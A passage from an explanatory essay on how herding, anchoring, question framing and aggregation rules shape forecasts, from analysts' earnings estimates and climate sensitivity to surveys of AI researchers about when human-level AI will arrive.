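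2. An honest forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. This is true on both sides of the consensus, because an honest analyst has already taken the consensus into account.
3. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and an analyst honestly expects $1.10. If she herds and publishes $1.05, actual earnings will be higher than her forecast more than half the time. If she exaggerates and publishes $1.15, they will be lower more than half the time.
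4. So count the share of above-consensus forecasts that proved too low, and the share of below-consensus forecasts that proved too high. Then average the two shares.
5. An average of 50% suggests honest forecasting. A higher figure suggests herding and a lower one suggests exaggeration.

Averaging the two shares corrects for surprises that affect every company. If an unexpectedly good year raises everyone's earnings, the share of above-consensus forecasts that prove too low might rise from 50% to 60%, but the share of below-consensus forecasts that prove too high would fall to about 40%, leaving the average at 50%. Analysts' use of the same evidence does not distort the result either, because the test does not depend on how close their forecasts are to one another.

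Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts with private reasons to expect higher earnings than the consensus tended to publish forecasts that were too high, while those with reasons to expect lower earnings tended to publish forecasts that were too low. The contest model predicts this exaggeration.

By contrast, *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* finds evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. In game theory, adding forecasters narrows the spread of forecasts if they want to match one another and widens it if they want to stand out. Mergers between brokerage firms provide a natural experiment, since they can change the number of analysts who follow a company for reasons unrelated to its earnings. The spread changed as one would expect if analysts wanted to match one another.

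Both findings could be right. An analyst may want to resemble her colleagues and also overrate her own information, as Estimize users did. If her overconfidence outweighs her wish to conform, her published forecasts will look exaggerated even though she has moved them towards the consensus.

*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* estimates that economists surveyed by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia devoted about 19% of their effort to making their forecasts similar to one another's. That share rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019. The estimate relies on the paper's model of herding, which could count shared uncertainty as copying.

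### Consensus forecasts anchored to the past

Campbell and Sharpe's *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices* (2007 working paper, published in a journal in 2009) tested whether professional forecasters anchor on the last published figure. It used surveys of forecasts for monthly American statistics, such as retail sales and industrial production, from the early 1990s to 2006. The model is F = λE + (1−λ)A, where F is the published consensus, E is an unbiased prediction, A is the previous month's figure or the average of the last few months, and λ is the weight on E. Without anchoring, λ would be 1.

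They found that forecasts typically put an excess weight of about 30% on the recent past, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.7. Suppose retail sales grew by 0.2% last month and the evidence points to 1.2% this month. The consensus would then be 0.9%, and the actual figure would on average be 0.3 percentage points higher, so anyone who knew the pattern could predict part of the forecasters' error.

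Bond traders apparently knew that the forecasts were anchored. Campbell and Sharpe compared interest rates on US government bonds five minutes before and ten minutes after each announcement. Rates moved in response to the unpredictable part of the forecast error, but not to the part caused by anchoring. A biased forecast does little harm when its users have seen enough past errors to correct for the bias.

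The result could also arise without individual anchoring, because Campbell and Sharpe studied the average of many forecasts, and such averages lean towards public figures even if every forecaster is honest. Forecasters can also agree on a familiar number because the actual figure is stable. The consensus forecast for monthly core consumer price inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 0.2% in 117 of 176 months, but the actual figure hardly varied either.

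### Physical constants and climate sensitivity

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, much more precise ones. The true value fell outside the physicists' published margins of error much more often than it should have. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The true figure is 299,792, which differs from his value by about four times his margin. Several measurements from the late 1920s onwards had clustered around the same wrong value.

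The physicists may have shared a source of error, since several of them used the same kind of electrical shutter to chop a beam of light. They may also have influenced one another without meaning to conform. In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman described how this can happen, using measurements of the electron's charge as his example. Physicists searched hard for mistakes when their results were far from the accepted value, he said, and less hard when they were close. Researchers who model AI timelines face the same temptation when a model produces a surprising date. Each correction may be justified, but if they look for errors only when a date seems odd, their results will drift towards the date they expected.

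Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The panel relied mainly on climate models from two groups, Syukuro Manabe's, which gave about 2 °C, and James Hansen's, which gave about 4 °C. Manabe later told the journalist Richard Kerr that Charney had chosen half a degree as a reasonable margin of error, subtracted it from the lower figure and added it to the higher.

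The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, kept the same range in its first three assessments, the last of them in 2001, although climate models and data had changed enormously. In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and colleagues (1998) argued that scientists had kept the numbers by changing what they meant. The range was useful because modellers, researchers on the effects of warming and policymakers could all refer to it, even though they understood it differently. This kind of anchoring is closer to a focal point than to the effect in the wheel of fortune experiment.

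The range did eventually change, though it took decades.

| Year | Source | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney's panel | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 1990, 1995, 2001 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5 °C |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4 °C |

The IPCC did not attach a probability to the range until 2007, when it gave one of at least two in three. The narrower 2021 range drew on studies that combined evidence from the physics of clouds and other processes, from warming since the 19th century, and from ancient climates.

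The range was also stable for a physical reason. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, raise this to 1.2 / (1−f), where f measures their combined strength. The warming is 2.4 °C if f is 0.5 and 4 °C if f is 0.7. A modest uncertainty about f therefore becomes a large uncertainty about warming, so scientists can learn a good deal about individual feedbacks without narrowing the range much.

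The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3 °C, the middle of Charney's range. A figure can last partly because it is convenient and still be about right. But nobody will observe the full warming for a very long time, and some scientists still dispute the estimate, including Hansen and colleagues, who argued for 4.8 °C in 2023.

### When seeing other forecasts helps

Seeing other people's estimates usually makes an individual's own estimate more accurate. It did in Becker and colleagues' groups and on Estimize. In Zurich, variance fell and group error did not rise, which implies that individuals became more accurate there too. The evidence conflicts on whether seeing others' estimates also makes the group's average more accurate.

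*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) argues that the effect of social influence on a group's accuracy depends on how varied and how accurate its first estimates are. If those estimates are centred on the truth, influence can hardly improve their average. If most of them are wrong in the same direction, influence that shifts them the other way will help.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, names centralisation, the degree to which a few people dominate what others see, as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that equal influence worked better when the first estimates were spread roughly evenly around their centre, but concentrated influence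 worked better when a few people had made enormous guesses.

This makes sense given the guesses at Switzerland's population density. A few huge numbers had ruined the average, so a group that followed one randomly chosen member would usually have done better. AGI forecasts are similarly skewed by a few dates very far in the future. But organisers of AI surveys usually report medians, which extreme answers barely affect, so there is less reason to welcome a dominant voice. Prominent AI forecasters are also not chosen at random. People may follow them because their dates are striking or because they run AI companies, neither of which makes them more accurate.

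A platform can control when forecasters see each other's forecasts more easily than how much those forecasts influence them. Estimize collected independent forecasts before revealing the others, so it could use either these or the ones made after the reveal. Most AI forecasters have already read other people's dates, so even their first forecasts would not be fully independent.

Almost all the people in these experiments exchanged only numbers. Exchanging reasons could work better, but it does not guarantee agreement. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), months of debate barely narrowed participants' differences about the risks from AI.

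### Why these tests need many resolved forecasts

Da and Huang could test their idea because companies announce earnings every quarter. If blind forecasting wins 60% of the time, a researcher needs about 150 announcements for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be tested this way, because AGI will arrive at most once.

The test that Bernhardt and colleagues used cannot detect herding when all the forecasts are compared with the same consensus and the same arrival date. Suppose the consensus is 2040 and AGI arrives in 2045. Every forecast earlier than 2040 was then too early, so the share of below-consensus forecasts that were too late is zero. The share of above-consensus forecasts that were too early can be at most 100%. The test detects herding only if the average of these two shares exceeds 50%, which is impossible here, however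 much herding there was. The same is true if AGI arrives before 2040.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) examined whether Metaculus users had moved towards the predictions of AI language models after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch, the community prediction had moved in that direction. But it had also moved towards what eventually happened, and no significant influence remained after Spiro adjusted for this, which requires knowing the outcomes. Detecting a small influence may take more questions.

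With 179 resolved questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but a standard power calculation using the study's figures gives about 1,300 for an 80% chance.

Researchers can also use resolved questions to measure the correlation between forecasters' errors. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds. At those levels, even an unlimited crowd is equivalent to about three to ten independent forecasters. Across 568 resolved questions, the errors of three language models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, making the three together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

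Forecasts can be tested for predictable revisions before the outcome is known. Campbell and Sharpe recount a 1987 study in which the economist William Nordhaus found that when forecasters raised their prediction of a given year's economic growth, they tended to raise it again later. This suggests that they were too slow to adjust their views to the news. Analysts could look for the same pattern in AI timelines, but a run of revisions towards earlier dates might also reflect a run of surprising progress. Nordhaus could also compare forecasts for many years of growth, whereas forecasts of AGI all concern the same event.

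A randomised experiment avoids this weakness because it can immediately measure how far people move towards a published date. Researchers would still have to wait for AGI to learn whether the movement improved the forecasts.

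## How question wording changes AI researchers' answers

ESPAI randomly assigns researchers differently worded questions about the same milestone, so two researchers with the same knowledge may see different versions. If the two groups' typical answers differ by decades, the wording must have caused the difference.

### How ESPAI recruits and divides its respondents

Katja Grace, who has led every edition of the survey, describes its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). In 2023 her team wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, everyone they could find contact details for among recent authors at the six venues. They announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people who worry about AI risk had no special reason to accept.

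About 15% of those invited answered at least one question. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. In 2022 she tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about advanced AI. None consistently changed the response rate.

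A low response rate matters only if the people who answer think differently from those who do not. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for an imbalance of that size would make the average date less than two years earlier. About 95% of those who started the survey reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The ordinary question they skipped most often was how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher.

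The survey had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. It had 2,778 in 2023, after the team expanded its list from two venues to six. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a fourth edition, which *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) dates to December 2024. The questions have stayed almost identical throughout.

Each respondent sees a randomly chosen part of the questionnaire. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about FAOL. Respondents were also randomly assigned one of two framings, which they kept throughout the survey. Some estimated the probability of an event by a stated year (the fixed-years framing), and others estimated how many years it would take to reach a stated probability (the fixed-probabilities framing). This created four random groups answering questions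 about what is arguably one event.

### Tasks and occupations

HLMI refers to machines doing every task, and FAOL to machines doing every occupation. The table gives the year by which each edition's combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Edition | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues report all of these dates except 2138, which comes from a prediction-market question about the next edition's FAOL date. They suggest several possible causes of the gap.

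One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Perhaps the FAOL respondents allowed for wars, bans or economic collapse. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 50. But for disruption alone to explain the difference, a typical researcher would have to think it at least 80% likely that something would halt progress within 50 years. That is hard to reconcile with the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

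The FAOL question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of the hardest case, they may have dated the whole milestone by it, while respondents asked about "every task" may have pictured an ordinary one. This would be enough to produce a gap between the answers if people rarely think about the hardest task unprompted. The organisers could test this by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the earlier questions.

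Another suggestion is that people think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The write-in answers are evidence against this. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs as the last occupation to be automated (91 answers), ahead of science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). If they had seen physical work as the main obstacle, more of them would probably have named plumbers or builders.

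Some respondents may have misread FAOL as requiring companies to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in a published review, so a researcher answering a survey for $50 could easily have made it too.

Journalists and analysts can cite either date, but *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports evidence that people cite the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date. AI Impacts, which organises the survey, also favoured the HLMI date in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), which gave a headline figure of 37 years until HLMI and acknowledged that it "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers. This choice affects how much experts seem to agree. ESPAI's HLMI date of 2047 looks close to the LEAP panel's 2050, but if the FAOL date of 2116 had become the standard figure, the two would appear to disagree widely.

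### Years and probabilities

The effect of the other split is easiest to see in respondents' raw answers, before curve fitting or aggregation. Adamczewski published these for 2023. The table shows the median answer to each question.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
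| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Respondents who had to name a time gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2043. Those who had to give a probability put the chance within 20 years at only 30%, and their median did not reach 50% until 40 years, or 2063. The time to a 10% chance also doubled, from five years in the first group to ten in the second.

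The two groups also differ between these points. A straight line through the fixed-probabilities group's answers implies a chance of about 23% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 77% within 40. The fixed-years group's medians were lower at all three points, at 10%, 30% and 50%. A tendency to stay near the middle of the scale when asked for probabilities can't explain this gap, because it would raise the early probabilities as well as lowering the late ones.

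Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, which gave 17 years under one framing and 34 under the other. They do not know which is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and got a combined forecast of 2047. The choice of framing matters less for comparisons over time, because every edition of the survey uses both. Even the longer 2023 figure, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that the two framings together gave in 2022.

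For FAOL, the fixed-probabilities group put a 10% chance at 40 years and a 50% chance at 70 years, which implies a chance of roughly 23% at 50 years. The fixed-years group gave a 10% chance at 50 years, less than half as much.

The FAOL date has a more serious problem, because the fixed-years answers contain almost no information about when that group expects a 50% chance of FAOL. The organisers did not ask these respondents about any time beyond 50 years, and the median respondent still thought FAOL very unlikely by then. The combined date of 2116 is 93 years after the survey, so for half of the respondents it depends on a curve extrapolated more than 40 years past their last answer.

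Asking when HLMI will be 90% likely presupposes that it will be at some point, which may explain part of the framing effect. Respondents who doubted this could express it only by typing a very large number. A few evidently did, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, against a median of 70. More moderate doubters may have typed 50 or 100. In the fixed-years framing, doubters could enter a low probability for every date.

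The years in the question may also act as a hint. A respondent asked about 10, 20 and 40 years could reasonably assume that the organisers expect the interesting changes within that range, and spread her probabilities across it. The organisers could test this by asking some people about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 20, 50 and 100. The existing data cannot show whether the years influence answers, because they differed only between HLMI and FAOL, which also differed in definition.

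The effect also appears for retail salespeople, a job that every respondent has seen someone do, so it does not depend on the vagueness of "every task" or "all occupations". Among respondents asked how likely AI was to be able to do this job by a given year, the median answer was 50% by 2043. Among those asked which year the probability would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. The gap was even wider for the 90% point, which the first group put at 2073 and at least 85% of the second group put earlier.

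### Round numbers

Many of the typed answers are round numbers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, Adamczewski gives the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile for six questions about HLMI and FAOL. Of these 18 figures, 16 are multiples of five and 13 are multiples of ten. If people had used every whole number equally, we would expect about four multiples of five.

Answers such as 20 and 50 years are round durations, not round dates, because the questionnaire asks for a number of years from now. In October 2023 they meant 2043 and 2073, so the survey gives little support to the idea that researchers converge on 2050. A respondent with 2050 in mind would have had to enter 27 in 2023, 28 in 2022 and 34 in 2016. Spikes at 27 in 2023 and 28 in 2022 would therefore be good evidence of a focal date, since people have no other obvious reason to favour those numbers.

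Adamczewski's box plots show the middle and spread of the typed answers, but cannot show a spike at a single number. His histograms show probabilities read off the fitted curves, which smooth out any spikes. AI Impacts publishes the full set of anonymised answers, so anyone could count how many people gave each number.

Some respondents may have had the year 2030 in mind. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the 15th percentile for a 50% chance of HLMI was seven years, which is 2030 when counted from 2023. It was one of only two figures out of 18 that are not multiples of five. This is weak evidence, though, because it is a single number, and seven is also a natural answer for someone who thinks five years is too soon and ten too long.

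Rounding makes the raw median sensitive to small changes in opinion. If 52% of respondents say 20 years or less and nearly everyone else says 30 or more, the median is 20. If 3% of respondents then change their answer from 20 to 30, the median jumps by ten years. Rounding can also hide change. A person who answers "20 years" in two successive surveys has moved her forecast date later by the time between them, perhaps without noticing.

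The headline date of 2047 is the year when the average of the fitted curves crosses 50%. It does not come from a cluster of answers, and nobody had to answer 2047 to produce it. Its closeness to 2050 is therefore not evidence that respondents were drawn to a round year. Its precision does not show that their opinions were precise, since the medians behind it were 20 and 40 years.

### Numbers inside the question

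Organisers sometimes put numbers into a question to help people answer it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one case from a survey about human extinction by 2100 that the Institute published in 2023. The median respondent gave 5% when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when asked for a chance of "1 in X" after reading examples of rare events. The first answer is 750,000 times the second.

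According to AI Impacts, one of the examples was the chance of being killed by lightning, which the survey put at 1 in 300,000. This figure may have worked as an anchor, like the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But it is also true, and it is relevant because it reminds people how small a probability can be. The answer format changed at the same time as the examples, and a percentage scale encourages whole numbers from 0 to 100. Together these changes had a huge effect, but the result doesn't show which of them was responsible.

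Grace doubts that the effect undermines ESPAI, in which the median respondent has repeatedly given a chance of at least 5% that AI will lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. She argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of respondents who had not. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and it would still be unclear which of the two answers was more reliable.

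Her point about rounding is persuasive if people have a number in mind before they see the question. But many may have only an impression, such as "unlikely but worth worrying about", which could become 5% on a percentage scale or one in several million on a scale marked with the odds of a lightning strike. Neither figure would then be a distorted version of the respondent's true belief, because the respondent had no number in mind.

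The same doubt applies to the near end of an AI timeline. ESPAI's combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. The survey gave half of the respondents the 10% figure and asked them to attach a number of years to it. In this fixed-probabilities framing, a researcher who put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 1 in 10,000 could not say so directly. The fixed-years framing did allow such an answer, and at least 15% of the respondents who received it gave HLMI no chance within ten years.

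### Numbers from earlier surveys

Respondents who followed the links in the 2023 invitation could also have read earlier forecast dates before giving their own. The links led to previous ESPAI results, including the abstract of the 2016 paper, which according to Grace is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones.

The framing experiments show that researchers' answers are unstable, but not whether researchers copied other people's forecasts. Because the wording was randomised, the groups that received different questions were equally likely to have followed the links, read the news and heard their colleagues' predictions. Any influence from those sources is therefore the same in both groups and cancels out when their answers are compared.

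The 2023 answers show no clear sign of a pull towards the 2022 survey's estimate, which put HLMI 37 years away. The 2023 medians were 20 years in one framing and 40 in the other. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years. Strong herding would have produced a narrower range, but weak herding could occur with a range of any width.

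The organisers also asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. About 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Nearly half therefore thought they were close to the typical view, although forecasts in the field commonly differ by 40 years. Either they counted large differences as close, or many of them did not know what their colleagues thought. People who do not know the consensus cannot copy it accurately, though they may still follow a particular person whose date they have read.

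A researcher whose answer doubles when the question changes probably has no firm date in mind, and so might be easier to influence. This is a plausible guess, which the organisers could test by printing the previous edition's date in half of the questionnaires, using the same method they already use to vary the wording.

### Forecasting what colleagues will think

Some LEAP questions explicitly ask panellists to predict the panel's own views. In the first survey, panellists read three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. They then estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress", rather than how likely each scenario was. The institute wants to reward accurate forecasts, but no official statistic will record whether progress was "rapid", so it uses a vote of the panel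 as the outcome to score against.

In November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. A critic objected in *A major flaw* that these were forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be closer to 90%.

The share of a panel that a forecaster expects to call progress rapid can be higher or lower than the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 25% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both may answer 25%, though the first gives rapid progress no chance. The second could also answer 0% if she reports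 the most likely vote share instead of the average. The average vote share equals the probability only when the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous.

This format can also make a divided panel look united. Suppose an optimist is certain of rapid progress and a pessimist is certain of slow progress. Both expect that, whatever happens, half the panel will choose the scenario that fits best and the rest will split evenly between the other two. The optimist then forecasts a 50% vote for rapid progress and the pessimist forecasts 25%. Although they disagree completely about AI progress, their answers differ by only 25 points because both are predicting how the same people will vote, not because either has copied the other.

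One author, replying on the forum in a personal capacity, at first defended the use of probabilities. He agreed that the text should make clear that each scenario was only the best match and that the outcome depended on the panel's judgment. The pseudonymous blogger titotal also raised the issue with the Forecasting Research Institute. By 2 December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that progress most closely resembled the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its public announcement of the panel.

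The critic also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write a song as good as a major label's releases, and unload some dishwashers. Respondents had no option for little or no progress, so those who expected a standstill had to choose "slow". The critic feared that the scale would act as an anchor and make large advances seem like the minimum to expect.

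The report's author answered that panellists could understand "best matching", under which the slow scenario also covers anything slower. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Events since then have made the scenario look less extreme. Todd notes that in April 2026 AI reached the time horizon that most forecasters had expected at the end of the year. But a realistic scale can still be an anchor. In a first reply, the author had said that LEAP was running its own framing tests and would publish them. The critic rightly replied that nobody can tell from a single version of a question how far it biases the answers.

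LEAP's question about AGI has a similar structure, since it too depends on a vote of the panel. A panellist has to predict how demanding her colleagues will be when they vote. They will vote after seeing systems that do not exist yet, so she has no reason to match their present forecasts. If she expects the technology in 2040 and thinks sceptical colleagues will need five years to accept it, her correct answer is 2045.

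## How many answers are combined into one date

The ESPAI organisers calculated the 2047 date from more than 5,000 separate numbers, and could have arrived at it even if no respondent had named that year. Other reasonable calculations on the same numbers give quite different dates. The choice of aggregation rule also affects how much respondents seem to agree on a date.

### From three answers to a curve

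Grace and colleagues used the same procedure for every milestone in the 2023 survey.

1. Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability.
2. The team removed unusable answers, such as probabilities that fell as the years went on. They dropped roughly 1,350 of 17,793 sets of answers. If someone typed "never", they entered 100,000,000 years.
3. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gave that person a probability for every year.
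4. For each year, they took the mean of everyone's probabilities. This produced one average curve.
5. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

The curves in step 3 are gamma curves, which statisticians often use for waiting times. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine a gamma curve. If a respondent gave the median HLMI answers in the fixed-probabilities framing (10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50), a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years would reach those probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years.

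Other respondents' answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski cites a respondent who thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when he refitted everyone's answers with curves that pass exactly through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed. He developed those curves himself and they run on a paid service, so he had no commercial reason to find that they made little difference.

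Step 4 matters more because averaging probabilities limits the effect of "never" answers. Someone who expects to wait 100 million years counts as 0% for any year of interest. Averaging the years themselves would let a few such answers dominate the mean. About 390 people gave a number of years for FAOL, and three answers of "never" among them would be enough to produce the mean of roughly 784,000 years.

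### What the average does with disagreement

If ten researchers each give HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031, their average is 20%. The average is also 20% if two are certain of it and eight think it impossible, although the first group agrees that HLMI is unlikely by then and the second is split between opposite views. The median differs, at 20% for the first group and zero for the second.

The early part of an average curve therefore depends heavily on the most optimistic respondents, and the late part on the most sceptical. Adamczewski compared means with medians for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations. In every case the median probability started below the mean and later overtook it. A minority with high probabilities pulls the mean up in the early years, and a minority with low probabilities pulls it down in later years, when most respondents think the event will probably have happened.

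FAOL is the most extreme example. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a few gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, many answers clustered near 0% and many others near 100%. An average of around 50% for those years would be far from most respondents' own answers.

Some of this split may come from the method, because the fixed-years group's probabilities for 2080 and 2100 are extrapolations. The framing effects also make some respondents' forecasts decades later than those of others with similar views. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions unstable, or even undefined, rather than divided.

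Readers can also mistake a precise average for agreement among forecasters. Grace and colleagues drew a 95% confidence interval around their average curve. The interval shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of researchers, and it was narrower in 2023 only because more people took part. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. If respondents share errors, the interval is too narrow even as a measure of precision, because they then amount to far fewer independent forecasters than the number who answered.

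### One survey, two sets of dates

For his own summary, Adamczewski combines the HLMI and FAOL answers and takes the median probability for each year. The table compares his dates with those from the original method.

| Forecast | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

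The 80% date for FAOL is more than 800 years away because the average can't reach 80% while a sizeable minority of the curves remain near zero.

Merging the two questions accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski notes that when he kept them separate, his method gave 50% dates very similar to those from the original method. Taking medians mainly narrows the forecast. The merged curve takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%, versus 79 for the original HLMI curve, even though the merged data include the much later FAOL answers.

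Adamczewski argues for merging because the two questions ask about arguably the same event, and because the original team already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, which also give different results. But those framings share a definition, while HLMI and FAOL are defined differently. Merging also requires a choice of weights. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers until the two counted equally. A different balance would give a different date, and nobody knows which balance would be more accurate.

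He has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is. He chose the median partly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. He was not certain that this always holds, but the reasoning is that a person's curve is at 50% or more in 2073 exactly when that person reaches 50% by then. So if half the group has reached 50% by 2073, the median probability for 2073 is 50% and the median year for 50% is 2073.

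He is much more confident that a summary should report the range of opinion. The middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, and from 25% to 100% that they would be by 2103. He recommends leaving out the 50% date and quoting two others, for example that experts think this automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

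People who cite the survey usually give only its HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Seven articles are a small sample, but Sarma and colleagues later did much the same. They present 2047, the HLMI date, as the survey's key finding on AGI and mention full automation only among the limitations of surveys. A reader who sees 2047 in several places may mistake one survey's result for a consensus among several sources.

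### Averaging probabilities or odds

Statisticians have proposed many other ways to combine probabilities. A prominent one is the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. This method multiplies n people's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

Adamczewski compares the methods on two pairs of forecasts.

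| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

If one of two forecasters says 0.1% instead of 1%, and the other gives a much higher probability, the ordinary mean barely changes, while the geometric mean falls by about two-thirds.

The geometric mean of odds gives extreme forecasts more weight, which helps if the people who make them have good reasons and hurts if they are merely overconfident. The problem is severe in ESPAI, where many respondents typed 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the mean zero whatever the other answers are, unless one of them is 100%, in which case the mean is undefined.

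One remedy is to replace extreme answers with milder ones before combining them, but the result then depends largely on the cut-off. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean of the ESPAI answers roughly matched a geometric mean in which probabilities below 10% were raised to 10% and those above 90% were lowered to 90%. So the published method in effect ignores the difference between a 10% chance and a 0.1% chance. He thinks this goes too far, since the organisers asked respondents for the years when the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

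However, small probabilities are the least stable answers people give, as the question about human extinction showed. A geometric mean of AI timelines would depend heavily on whether a sceptic typed 1% or 0.01%, and that choice may depend more on the questionnaire than on the sceptic's evidence. The ordinary mean seems safer for the early years of a timeline, though it gives optimists a lot of weight there.

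### Pushing the average away from 50%

All these methods give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be wrong even when every forecaster is perfectly rational. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. Two experts have each seen one toss land heads, so each forecasts a 2/3 chance that the next toss will be heads. If they saw the same toss, the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it is 3/4, because there have been two heads. The experts' forecasts are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone which answer is right.

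The remedy is extremizing, which means pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. A common method is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. In the coin example, two different tosses should change the odds from 2:1 to 3:1, which takes a power of about 1.6.

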